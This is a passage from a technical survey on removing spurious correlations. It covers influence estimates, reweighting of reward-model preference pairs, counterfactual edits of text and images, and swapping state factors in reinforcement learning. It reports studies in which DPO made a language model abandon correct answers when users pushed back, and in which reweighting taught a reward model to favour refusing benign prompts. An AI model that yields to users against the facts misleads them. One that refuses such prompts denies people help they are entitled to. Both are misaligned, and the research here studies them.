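Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, instead correct the last step, from parameters to output. With $u_S = H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla \ell_i$ and $H_f$ the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, they add

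$$\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S,$$

which is a sum over pairs of examples. If $f$ is a test loss and $S$ contains near-duplicates that each raise it, the plain sum counts their overlapping effects again and again and promises too much from deleting them all. The new term reduces that promise. On six combinations of datasets and models, up to a small image network called ResNet-9, the corrected estimates followed actual retraining substantially better than the plain sum.

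The correction would matter less for D3M in a linear model, because D3M predicts margins and the margin of a logistic regression is linear in its parameters, which makes $H_f$ zero. A deep network's margin has curvature, but Heo and colleagues tested their estimator on retraining and data selection, not on worst-group accuracy.

### Reweighting preference pairs

Reward models learn from preference pairs, which rarely come with group labels, but a benchmark can replace a labelled validation set. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used RM-Bench, which provides a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has the richer style on the Easy split, the same style as the incorrect response on the Normal split, and the plainer style on the Hard split.

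A reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, was trained on 74,508 preference pairs from the public Skywork dataset. It picked the correct response in 87.6% of Easy comparisons and 70.6% of Normal ones. In Hard comparisons, where style and correctness conflict, its accuracy was 42.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

To find the pairs responsible, Wang and colleagues sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model that still fitted the training data well. They then computed the susceptibility of each benchmark split $s$ to each training pair $j$,

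$$\chi_{sj} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_s,\; \ell_j - L\big),$$

where $\phi_s$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair and $L$ is the average training loss. If the versions that do relatively well on pair $j$ also tend to do well on the Hard split, $\chi_{sj}$ is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. A susceptibility is thus a close relative of an influence estimate.

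D3M uses its estimates to decide what to delete. Patterning, as this method is called, uses them to set a weight for every pair:

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j .$$

Here $d\mu$ lists the desired changes in the benchmark losses, and the pseudo-inverse $\chi^\dagger$ gives the smallest weight changes that should produce them. Wang and colleagues chose $d\mu = (2, -1, -2)$ for Easy, Normal and Hard, with a strength $\alpha$ of 250. About 5% of the resulting weights were negative. For those pairs, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value.

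After retraining, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points to 56.6%, and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points to 73.6%. Normal accuracy, where style gives no help, fell from 70.6% to 69.1%. The model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. Reweighting pairs by length did much worse. It made Hard accuracy higher than Easy accuracy and lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, far more than removing examples did.

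The weights also lowered accuracy by 44.1 points on the Easy comparisons for RM-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long, helpful answer over a short refusal. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, and in 27% of them it had reversed the preference, which taught the model to favour refusing. Resetting their weights to 1 removed about two-thirds of the drop without reducing the gain on Hard comparisons.

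A more detailed target, with separate losses for each kind of prompt, avoided nearly all of this damage. It raised hard accuracy by 10.2 points and overall accuracy by 1.7. But it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

These results need some caution because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, and Wang and colleagues had also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The weight changes were also far larger than the linear theory covers. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors, but it may be worth doing once for a whole family of models, since the same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 on a larger one. The gain on a Llama model was only 2.8 points. Wang and colleagues also see a possible use for susceptibilities in choosing ties, which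 a later section covers.

The first paper on the method, *Patterning* (2026), used small models. In one task, checking whether parentheses balance, two algorithms fit the training data. Reweighting examples that distinguish the two changed how often models learned each one. Even there, the researchers had to know what the two algorithms were.

### When the cause is spread across the data

Deleting a few examples works only if the failure depends on just a few. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe a case where it does not. They asked OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training data, 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after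 it.

The roughly 260,000 preference pairs contain no obvious examples of the assistant giving way. Only 11 involve a user correcting a fact, and the assistant never abandons a correct answer in them. But in about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The large model gives way 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO trains on the difference between the two responses, and it apparently passed on this tendency along with the better writing. Training on only these pairs produced a model that gave way 35% of the time, while reversing every preference in them lowered the rate to 0.6%.

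Blank and colleagues then tried filtering the training data. They measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activations on the test questions, and ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between each pair's two responses matched that change. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by this method had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, removing as many as 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

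That filter compares activations and does not estimate the effect of removing a pair, so the result is not a direct test of D3M or Patterning. A second experiment, which trained on random subsets, is harder to dismiss. About 75,000 of the large-model and small-model pairs were enough to reach the full 32%, so more than 70% of the data could be removed without any improvement. With so much redundancy, removing any single pair should change almost nothing, and an influence estimate built from single removals would probably miss the combined effect of removing many pairs. This is much like the case of identical copies that Koh and colleagues analysed.

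Changing how the pairs are produced looks more promising. Blank and colleagues recommend taking the chosen and rejected responses from models with similar rates of sycophancy, for instance by having a judge pick both from a large pool of models. Training on the half of the OLMo data made with such a judge produced less than half the increase in sycophancy. Tülu 3, another open model, used only judged pairs, and its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses in those pairs with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

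*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also finds that OLMo 3 is unusual. It measures how far each training example points in the direction that represents sycophancy inside the model. The preference data scored higher than the ordinary fine-tuning data only for OLMo 3. For Tülu 3 and a third model, SmolLM3, it scored about the same or lower.

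## Counterfactual edits of labelled text and images

Counterfactual augmentation adds new examples to a dataset, whereas deletion and reweighting use only the examples it already contains. Each new example is a copy of a training example with one factor changed and the rest held fixed, and it is given the label that is correct for the altered copy.

### Rewriting film reviews

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to rewrite IMDb film reviews so that positive reviews became negative and negative ones positive. Each revised review had to fit the opposite label and stay coherent, and workers were told to make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the description of a scene in a sports movie from one of the "worst" to one of the "wildest", and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10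 to 8. Others added sarcasm, or wrote that something was "supposed to be" fantastic. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned 65 cents for it.

The final dataset has 2,440 reviews, each with one revision. Kaushik and colleagues used 1,707 of these pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. They trained several models, including a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier that uses word frequencies, and a Bi-LSTM, a small network that reads the text in both directions. The table gives accuracy in percent on original and revised test reviews:

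| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both, about 3,400 | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

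An SVM trained only on the original reviews does hardly better than guessing on the revised ones. In the original reviews, "horror" tends to appear with a negative label and "romantic" with a positive one. Workers kept these words when they edited the reviews to reverse the label, so in the revised reviews each word tends to appear with the opposite label. In the combined set, each word appears equally often with both labels and so doesn't help predict either. When Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews, the remaining text was compatible with either label, but the SVM trained on it still classified 57.8% of the test reviews correctly, and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%.

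Comparing the last two rows separates the effect of the edits from the effect of more data. When revisions replace half of the originals, the SVM loses 1.4 points on original reviews and gains 33 on revised ones, while BERT loses 1.7 and gains 9. BERT had less room to improve, perhaps because it had already been trained on much other text in which the spurious patterns did not hold.

Revisions also improved accuracy on other kinds of text. With the amount of training data held fixed, including revisions raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. The Bi-LSTM gained between 8 and 17 points. Accuracy fell in only one of the 15 combinations of model and test set, by 0.7 points. BERT could tell revisions from originals with 77.3% accuracy, so a model might have learned a separate rule for each,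 but separate rules would be of little use on product reviews that nobody had revised.

### Label-flipping and label-preserving edits

Workers in this experiment changed the core feature, and the label changed with it. An editor can also change only the spurious feature and keep the label. For example, suppose an invented collection has 100 horror reviews, 30 of them positive, and 100 romance reviews, 70 of them positive. One of the positive horror reviews is "A horror film with a wonderful cast".

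| | Label-flipping edit | Label-preserving edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited copy | "A horror film with a dreadful cast", negative | "A romantic film with a wonderful cast", positive |
| What the pair teaches | The verdict on the cast changes the label | The genre does not change the label |
| Horror reviews after editing every review | 100 positive, 100 negative | 100 positive, 100 negative |
| Correlations removed | Those of every feature the edit leaves alone | Only that of the edited feature |
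| What the editor must know | What determines the label | Which feature is spurious |

Label-flipping edits and label-preserving edits of the genre both remove the correlation between genre and label. If long reviews also tend to be positive, label-flipping edits that preserve length remove that correlation too, even if nobody has noticed it. The genre edits leave it as strong as before, because each copy keeps its original's length and label.

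This makes label-flipping edits attractive when the spurious features are unknown. Label-preserving edits need a named feature, although *UNMASK* has a language model propose candidates, as a later section describes. Both kinds of edit can also be made to the responses that train reward models, which have their own section.

### Counterfactual invariance and the direction of causation

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal version of what label-preserving edits aim for. Let $Z$ be the factor that should not matter, such as genre, and let $X(z)$ be the text that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$ and all else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

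$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

Pairs of edited texts make it possible to train a predictor directly for invariance to $Z$. Veitch and colleagues consider ordinary data in which $Z$ is recorded but there are no such pairs. They derive conditions that every invariant predictor meets, and the right condition depends on how the data was generated.

In film reviews, the label causes the text because a reviewer has an opinion and writes to express it. Suppose fans of romance rate 70% of films positively and fans of horror 30%. A model that perfectly recognizes each reviewer's opinion will correctly predict "positive" more often for romance. Its predictions are independent of genre only among reviews with the same rating, which is written $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. If the genres are equally common, requiring the same share of positive predictions for both would force errors on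 at least 20% of the reviews.

The text can also cause the label, as when shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it is helpful. Suppose $Z$ is the review's sentiment, books attract more positive reviews than clothes, and people who buy books vote "helpful" more readily. Sentiment then predicts the votes without causing them. A model that judges only how informative a review is should give positive and negative reviews the same distribution of scores overall, $f(X) \perp Z$. Among the reviews voted helpful, however, the negative ones should score higher on average, because fewer of them are about books and so they had to be more informative to earn the vote. If the association instead comes from how examples were selected for the dataset, and sentiment has no bearing on helpfulness, the scores should again be independent of sentiment within each label.

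Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with a penalty on violations of one condition or the other. In one test they altered common words such as "the" to carry a spurious signal about the star ratings of clothing reviews. Penalizing dependence on the signal within each rating, the correct choice here, reduced the share of predictions that changed with the signal to 1.4%. The other penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, with a large loss of accuracy. In another test where the label caused the text, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to edited adjectives than it was with no penalty. On MultiNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, only the correct penalty improved worst-group accuracy.

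A predictor can meet the condition without being invariant, because the condition applies to whole distributions rather than to each text. Invariance also isn't always desirable. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore that added detail, even though it would be useful on new data.

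### Edits that cover too few core features

An edit that flips the label breaks the correlation between the label and every feature the edit leaves unchanged, including core features. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, illustrate this with a premise about two children eating pizza. To contradict the statement that the two children are eating something, a worker can change "eating" to "drinking". The number of children then appears once with each label, so it looks irrelevant. A model trained on such pairs may learn to compare only verbs and miss the contradiction when an edit changes "two" to "three".

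They analyse the problem in a linear model with one group of core features and one equally strong group of spurious features. Let $a$ be the share of the core signal that the edits cover, measured by squared length. They prove that edits can leave the model further from the ideal predictor than no edits at all, and put the threshold at $a \approx 0.77$. Solving the model as they state it gives a lower threshold. The squared distance from the ideal predictions is

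$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)} \text{ with edits,} \qquad \frac{1}{6} \text{ without,}$$

and the two are equal at $a = 0.5$. Either way, edits that cover only a small part of the core signal do more harm than good in this model.

Joshi and He then sorted the crowdsourced edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa on one type at a time. The data were sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection much like MultiNLI that Kaushik and colleagues had also asked workers to revise. Every training set had 1,400 examples. The columns give accuracy in percent on different types of edit:

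| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on one narrow type of edit improves performance on that type but usually hurts it on others. Training on replaced phrases transfers best to other types, probably because the category is broad enough to include many of them. Adding more types of edit while keeping the training set the same size improved accuracy on MultiNLI, which supports this explanation.

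Workers' habits also created new shortcuts. They often produced contradictions by adding "not" or "no", so the edited data tied negation to contradiction more closely than the ordinary data did. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edits and 63.3% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. The edits also strengthened the link between entailment and pairs whose two sentences share most of their words.

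The advantage of edited data shrinks with more training data and stronger models. On SNLI it lasted only up to about 2,000 training examples. On MultiNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% with ordinary pairs, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had reached a similar conclusion, and added that if an edit takes a worker as long as a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

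These failures occurred on sentence pairs and, in a second experiment by Joshi and He, on yes-or-no questions. Film reviews may be easier because a worker who reverses the sentiment of a whole review has to change nearly every opinion in it.

### Edits made by language models

Language models make edits easy to produce, so engineers can target particular shortcuts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the two-word phrases most closely tied to a label in sentence-pair data. A language model then rewrites the first sentence to change the label but leaves the second sentence, which contains the phrase, unchanged, so the phrase now appears with conflicting labels. Several other language models check that the edit is natural and the new label is correct.

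Such checks are needed because many edits fail to flip the label. *iFlip* (2026) improves an edit over several rounds of feedback, and its edits flip the label nearly twice as often as those made by asking a language model once. The single attempts must therefore have failed about half the time or more on average. Higher success rates came with larger edits, which are more likely to change other features.

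*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) let a model rewrite film reviews more freely, and in some settings these larger edits were more useful as training data than workers' minimal edits. This fits the findings of Joshi and He, since a freer rewrite probably changes more of the core features. The effect of synthetic edits also depends on how many are added. In *CREST* (2023), edits equal to 4% of the IMDb data improved accuracy on every out-of-domain test, but when they equalled 85% of the data, accuracy on those tests had begun to fall.

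*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* uses label-preserving edits without retraining the model. In one task, a model classifies biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals. In its training data, 95% of the people in one occupation were of one gender, and 95% of those in the other occupation were of the other gender. If the rest of a biography fits both jobs equally well, the model predicts "attorney" with a probability of 5% or 95%, depending on the person's gender. Claude Opus writes a male and a female version of the biography, and averaging the two predictions gives the correct probability of 50%.

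The fine-tuned models ranked a random attorney and paralegal in the right order only 27% of the time on test data with the correlation reversed. Averaging over edits raised this to 93%, compared with 94% for models trained on balanced data. In a second task, grading mathematical solutions, the shortcut was the user's stated opinion. Models fine-tuned only on the labels improved from 8% to 68%, well short of the 79% from balanced training.

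### Edits made by image models

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) cuts the bird out of each Waterbirds training photograph and uses an image generator to paint four new backgrounds, two of water and two of land. The new backgrounds are balanced, but the original photographs stay in the training set, so the background still matches the bird in 59% of the pictures.

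Training on these pictures with group DRO gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 70.8% for ERM on the original photographs. Yadav and colleagues then added a stage that trains the network to compute similar features for the same bird on different backgrounds, which raised the figure to 92.5%. But in the same comparison, group DRO without edits scored 91.6% and last-layer retraining scored 92.3%, so on Waterbirds the edits add almost nothing to what group labels already provide.

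Counterfactual edits seem more useful when the training data lack the right exceptions to the spurious correlation. In the MetaShift task, the training set shows cats mostly indoors and dogs outdoors, while the test set shows both on shelves, a setting absent from training. The full method reached 81.7% accuracy on the worse class, compared with 72.8% for last-layer retraining. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) removes all 240 exceptions from the Waterbirds training set, which lowers group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 82.2% to 27.6%. Swapping backgrounds can recreate the missing groups, but it requires some knowledge of where the bird is, which the paper's method learns from 287 additional images with coarse labels.

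*SAGE* (2026) generates entirely new images for underrepresented clusters without using group labels. It reports worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, where JTT reached 81.1%.

### Edits that change too much

Hair colour is harder to separate from gender than a background is from a bird, because an image generator has learned the same correlations that the edits are meant to break. According to *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), a generator guided only by text instructions often falls back on these correlations, so even a small edit can cause unrelated changes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of fast editing methods that change a person's gender along with their hair colour.

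Suppose hair colour is the label, the two hair colours are equally common, and so are the two genders. If every edit changes only the hair, the correlation between hair and gender drops to zero in the combined data. If a random share $q$ of the edits also changes gender, those copies preserve the original correlation, and the combined data has $q$ times that correlation.

Measured error rates for counterfactual edits are scarce and hard to compare. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025) had Llama 3 8B edit texts to give them one quality and checked whether the edits also affected another. Texts edited to be more "humorous" came out more "offensive" than control texts in 99% of comparisons and more "stereotypical" in 84%. These pairs of qualities were suspected failures, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary edits.

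For images, Yadav and colleagues discard any picture in which a detector no longer finds the animal. On a set of fox and wolf photographs, this left 8,326 of a possible 10,030 pictures. The loss of about 17% includes some pictures whose original had already failed the check. An animal that had changed but was still recognizable would pass, so they also paste the original animal back into each picture. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) prompts Gemini to change one attribute, such as an animal's colour, and keep the rest of the scene, but still reports difficulty producing unambiguous images.

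Scattered labelling errors may do little harm, because they mostly add noise. When *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) removed the edited image-caption pairs that people had judged to be wrongly labelled, the trained model's performance hardly changed. An image editor that changes gender whenever it changes hair colour is more harmful, because each edited image repeats the correlation it was supposed to break.

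## Recombining experience in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent trains on transitions, which are records of its own experience. Each contains a state $s$, the action $a$ that the agent took, the next state $s'$ and a reward. Many algorithms store transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, so engineers can add invented ones to the buffer. An edited transition needs a whole next state that could really have followed, whereas an edited film review needs only a correct label. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) take the parts of that next state from other real transitions, a method called counterfactual data augmentation (CoDA).

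### Local causal models

CoDA needs a state made of separate factors, $s = (s^1, \dots, s^n)$, such as the position and velocity of each object. A causal graph has an arrow to a factor from another factor, or from part of the action, if changing the source can directly change that factor at the next time step. In billiards, any ball can hit any other at some point, so a graph that holds for the whole game connects every pair of balls. At most moments, though, few balls are touching.

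A local causal model covers only a limited set of states and actions, and leaves out the arrows that are inactive there. For a robot with two arms, the model splits into a left half and a right half as long as the arms are too far apart to touch. A mask records which arrows are active at a given moment:

$$M_{ij}(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x^i \text{ influences } s'^j \text{ near } (s,a), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

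where $x^i$ is a state factor or a part of the action. If the dynamics are smooth, the entry is zero when the derivative of $s'^j$ with respect to $x^i$ is zero.

### The swap step by step

CoDA works as follows:

1. Draw two transitions from the buffer and compute the mask of each.
2. Find a factor, or a group of factors, that has no arrows to or from the rest in either transition.
3. Copy the first transition. Overwrite the group's current values, its next values and any action that belongs to it with those from the second.
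4. Compute the mask of the invented state and action, and discard the copy if the group is no longer independent.
5. Recompute the reward.

Suppose a robot gripper and two pucks share a table, with positions measured along it in centimetres. In one experiment, Pitis and colleagues treated objects as independent if they were more than 10 cm apart, and the action always belonged to the gripper. The reward here is 0 if both pucks end up within 5 cm of their targets, at 33 and 75, and −1 otherwise. The positions are invented:

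| | Gripper | Puck A | Puck B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First transition | 10 → 12 | 30 → 33 | 60 → 60 | −1 |
| Second transition | 50 → 48 | 5 → 5 | 80 → 76 | −1 |
| First, with puck B from the second | 10 → 12 | 30 → 33 | 80 → 76 | 0 |
| First, with puck A from the second | 10 → 12 | 5 → 5 | 60 → 60 | Discarded |

The third row shows a success that occurred in neither source, and copying the old reward of −1 would have taught the agent to avoid it. In the last row, the gripper starts 5 cm from puck A and might push it, so the copied next position may be wrong.

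The mask does not rule out every impossible combination. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one of them icy. Within either room the floor never changes, so movement seems independent of the floor, but a long slide copied from the icy room could not happen in the other. CoDA therefore also assumes that each factor follows the same equations in both sources and in the copy.

If $n$ transitions all split into the same $m$ independent parts, swapping parts can produce up to $n^m$ different transitions. For 1,600 transitions with four separately moving objects, that is about 6.5 trillion.

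### Learning from fewer real transitions

CoDA was mainly meant to improve sample efficiency, which means learning more from each real transition. Pitis and colleagues first tested it with an agent that kept collecting experience as it trained. The agent had to steer up to four bouncing objects to their targets, and CoDA expanded its data about eightfold. CoDA performed best on every version of the task when it used the simulator's true mask. A learned mask gave a smaller improvement over the same agent without CoDA. These results come from three random seeds.

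In the batch experiment, the agent trained on a fixed set of transitions from a version of the video game Pong, whose state had three factors, two paddles and a ball. The table gives success rates in percent. The column before MBPO uses CoDA's own mask network as a simulator, and MBPO is a stronger simulator made of seven networks.

| Real transitions | Real data only | With data simulated by the mask network | With data simulated by MBPO | With three CoDA transitions per real one |
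|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 18.5 | 40.9 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 17.4 | 36.6 | 64.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 66.4 | 82.7 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 44.2 | 77.9 | 87.8 |

Training on 100,000 real transitions with CoDA gave better results than training on 250,000 without it. Using five generated transitions per real one worked slightly worse than using three, which Pitis and colleagues attribute to the data differing too much from what the agent encounters in play.

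The third experiment used a robot arm that had to push a block to a goal or slide two pucks onto their targets. The baseline already used hindsight experience replay, which relabels an attempt as if the place the object reached had been the goal. CoDA with the 10 cm rule roughly doubled the baseline's sample efficiency.

### Errors in the inferred structure

Pitis and colleagues learned the mask by training a small transformer to predict the next state and recording which inputs its attention used for each output. Using this network as a simulator made the Pong agent worse, but its masks were good enough for CoDA. A mask only has to record whether two objects interact, which is easier than predicting where they will end up.

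Missing a real interaction is a much worse mask error than including a false one. A false interaction makes CoDA lose a usable swap, whereas a missed one may lead it to generate a puck that changes direction although nothing hit it. Pitis and colleagues therefore say that a rule for identifying independence must produce few false positives, but can miss many real cases.

They also tried a mask that always declares all factors independent, so that swaps are made regardless of collisions. They trained a network to predict the next state from 2,000 real transitions. It stopped overfitting when they added about 35,000 transitions generated with the true mask. When they used the always-independent mask instead, the network did only a little better than with no swaps.

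CoDA can distort the data even when its mask is correct. It swaps only factors that are not interacting, so the enlarged buffer contains a smaller share of collisions and pushes than the agent's real experience does. These interactions matter most for a robot whose task is to push things. The experiments suggest that agents tolerate this bias fairly well, but Pitis and colleagues left a full study of it to later work.

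*Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) simplifies the structure by assuming that objects rarely affect each other. It swaps only objects that the agent is not currently influencing. It also omits the final validity check, because its learned measure of influence would be unreliable on invented states.

### Predicting the outcome with a model

CoDA can swap only parts that share no influences. If a robot sweeps two boxes with a hook, the hook affects both, so neither box can be swapped alone. Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, replace the copied outcome with a prediction. Their model predicts each factor only from its parents, the factors and actions that influence it at that moment:

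$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_i P_i\big(s'^i \mid \mathrm{Pa}_i(s,a)\big).$$

If the data include examples of the hook with each box separately, the model can predict what happens to all three together, as long as the boxes don't touch. MoCoDA generates such combinations, predicts what happens next and computes the reward. Engineers can choose which combinations to generate more often.

The training data showed a robot sweeping exactly one of two boxes to one side of the table and leaving the other in the middle. In the test, the robot had to sweep both to the same side, with no chance to practise. These are the success rates in percent for the two learning algorithms that made any progress, averaged over three seeds:

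| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Real transitions | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| MoCoDA | 20.7 | 38.7 |
| MoCoDA, with box positions spread evenly | 64.7 | 84.0 |
| The same, but predicted by a model without causal structure | 15.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the success depended on Pitis and colleagues giving the model the true mask and knowing that the positions of the boxes were what mattered. In a simpler navigation task, where the older CoDA also works, MoCoDA added little. TD3-BC reached the goal in 40.0 steps with real data, 21.4 with CoDA and 21.0 with MoCoDA.

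*Look Back* (2026) describes a counterfactual world model, which takes what happened after one action and edits it into what would have happened after another, under the same random events. Such a model can be easier to learn than an ordinary simulator when the environment is more complex than the agent's actions. But it does not recombine state factors, so by itself it would not remove a correlation between them.

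### When a swap breaks a spurious correlation

In the box-sweeping data, a box at the side always appeared with a box in the middle, and MoCoDA helped by breaking this pattern. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) mainly aim to break such correlations. In one of their tasks, a robot has to lift a cube that, during training, is always green on the left of the table and red on the right.

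If colour and position are separate factors, swapping colours between randomly paired transitions makes colour and position independent in the invented data. When the two sides are equally common, the colour matches the side in half of the invented transitions. With three invented transitions per real one, it matches in 62.5% of all the data, down from 100%. But if the state treats the cube and its colour as one factor, a swap moves colour and position together, and they still match in 100% of the data. CoDA swaps whole objects, so it can break correlations between objects but not between one object's properties.

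Recombining experience can work even when the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation. Upweighting could not help in the cube example, because there are no red cubes on the left to upweight.

Ding and colleagues pick one number $i$ in the state at random and replace it with its value in another transition, $k$. They choose $k$ from a batch to maximize

$$\frac{\|s_t^i - s_k^i\|^2}{\|s_t^{\neg i} - s_k^{\neg i}\|^2},$$

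where $s^{\neg i}$ is the rest of the state. The rule favours a transition that differs greatly in the chosen number and little in everything else. A drive in daytime traffic might take its brightness from an evening drive and become a drive in evening traffic.

A learned causal model then predicts the next state and the reward. A penalty on the number of arrows in the model discourages the use of unnecessary inputs. Unlike CoDA, the method does not check for independence, and Ding and colleagues concede that some swaps break real causal links. An ordinary algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains on the mixture of real and altered transitions.

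They built eight tasks in driving and robotics simulators. In the table, a score of 1 is what plain SAC earns in its own training environment:

| Task | Pattern in training | Test | SAC | With swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Many cars by day, none in the evening | Reversed | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Behavior | The other car accelerates | It slows down to block | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross on green | They cross on red | 0.81 | 1.04 |
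| CarType | Trucks are slow, motorcycles fast | Reversed | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Lift | Green cube on the left, red on the right | Reversed | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | Opposite sides | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | The shape of the dirt matches the side the cube is on | Reversed | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Door | Near doors have low handles, far doors high ones | Reversed | 0.08 | 0.61 |

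The average rises from 0.40 to 0.91, with almost no loss in the training environments. Adding random noise to the states, a common way to make policies robust, lowers the average to just over 0.3. The noise changes each state only slightly, so it doesn't turn an evening with few cars into one with many.

In Brightness, CarType, Lift and Wipe, one of the correlated features is irrelevant to the task, like the background in Waterbirds. In the other four, both features matter, but the policy was never trained on the new combination. Penalizing SAC for using more inputs helped with the irrelevant features but not with the new combinations.

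Recomputing the next state and reward after a swap seems to matter as much as the swap itself. On Behavior, the full method scored 1.02. It scored 0.66 without swaps and 0.41 with swaps but the original next state and reward, although the results varied too much to be sure which of the last two was worse. The method worked when 20% to 70% of transitions were altered. At 1% it gave no protection, and above 80% the policy did badly even in training conditions.

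Ding and colleagues designed both the tasks and the method, and in tasks like Lift the correlation is between numbers that the method can swap separately. They also tested MoCoDA, which averaged about 0.25, well below plain SAC. But they gave it an approximate causal graph instead of the true one, and it lost about a third of the reward even in the training environments. The result is therefore better evidence of the harm a wrong graph can do than of how well MoCoDA works.

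### What the state and the reward must allow

All these methods need a state already divided into suitable factors, which even a simulator may not supply. In the standard block-pushing task, the state includes the block's position relative to the gripper. This feature ties the two together, so Pitis and colleagues removed it before applying CoDA. Ding and colleagues have tested their method only on states containing 12 to 110 numbers.

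The factors must also interact weakly enough that they can sometimes be swapped. In a tightly packed pile of objects, for example, almost every factor depends on its neighbours, so CoDA could swap little. MoCoDA allows shared influences but still relies on each factor having only a few parents.

Getting the reward right is the hardest requirement when the aim is to correct what a policy has learned to pursue. In the puck example, a formula gives the right reward for any position. For Pong, Pitis and colleagues trained a classifier on the existing data to predict rewards, and Ding and colleagues also used a learned reward. If every successful lift in the data involved a green cube on the left, a learned reward might depend on the colour, the position or both. When the swap creates a red cube on the left, that reward could label it a failure. Nothing in the training data would correct this.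 Lin and colleagues proved the same difficulty for pooled data with two candidate core features. A penalty on extra inputs favours a simpler reward, which may not be the intended one.

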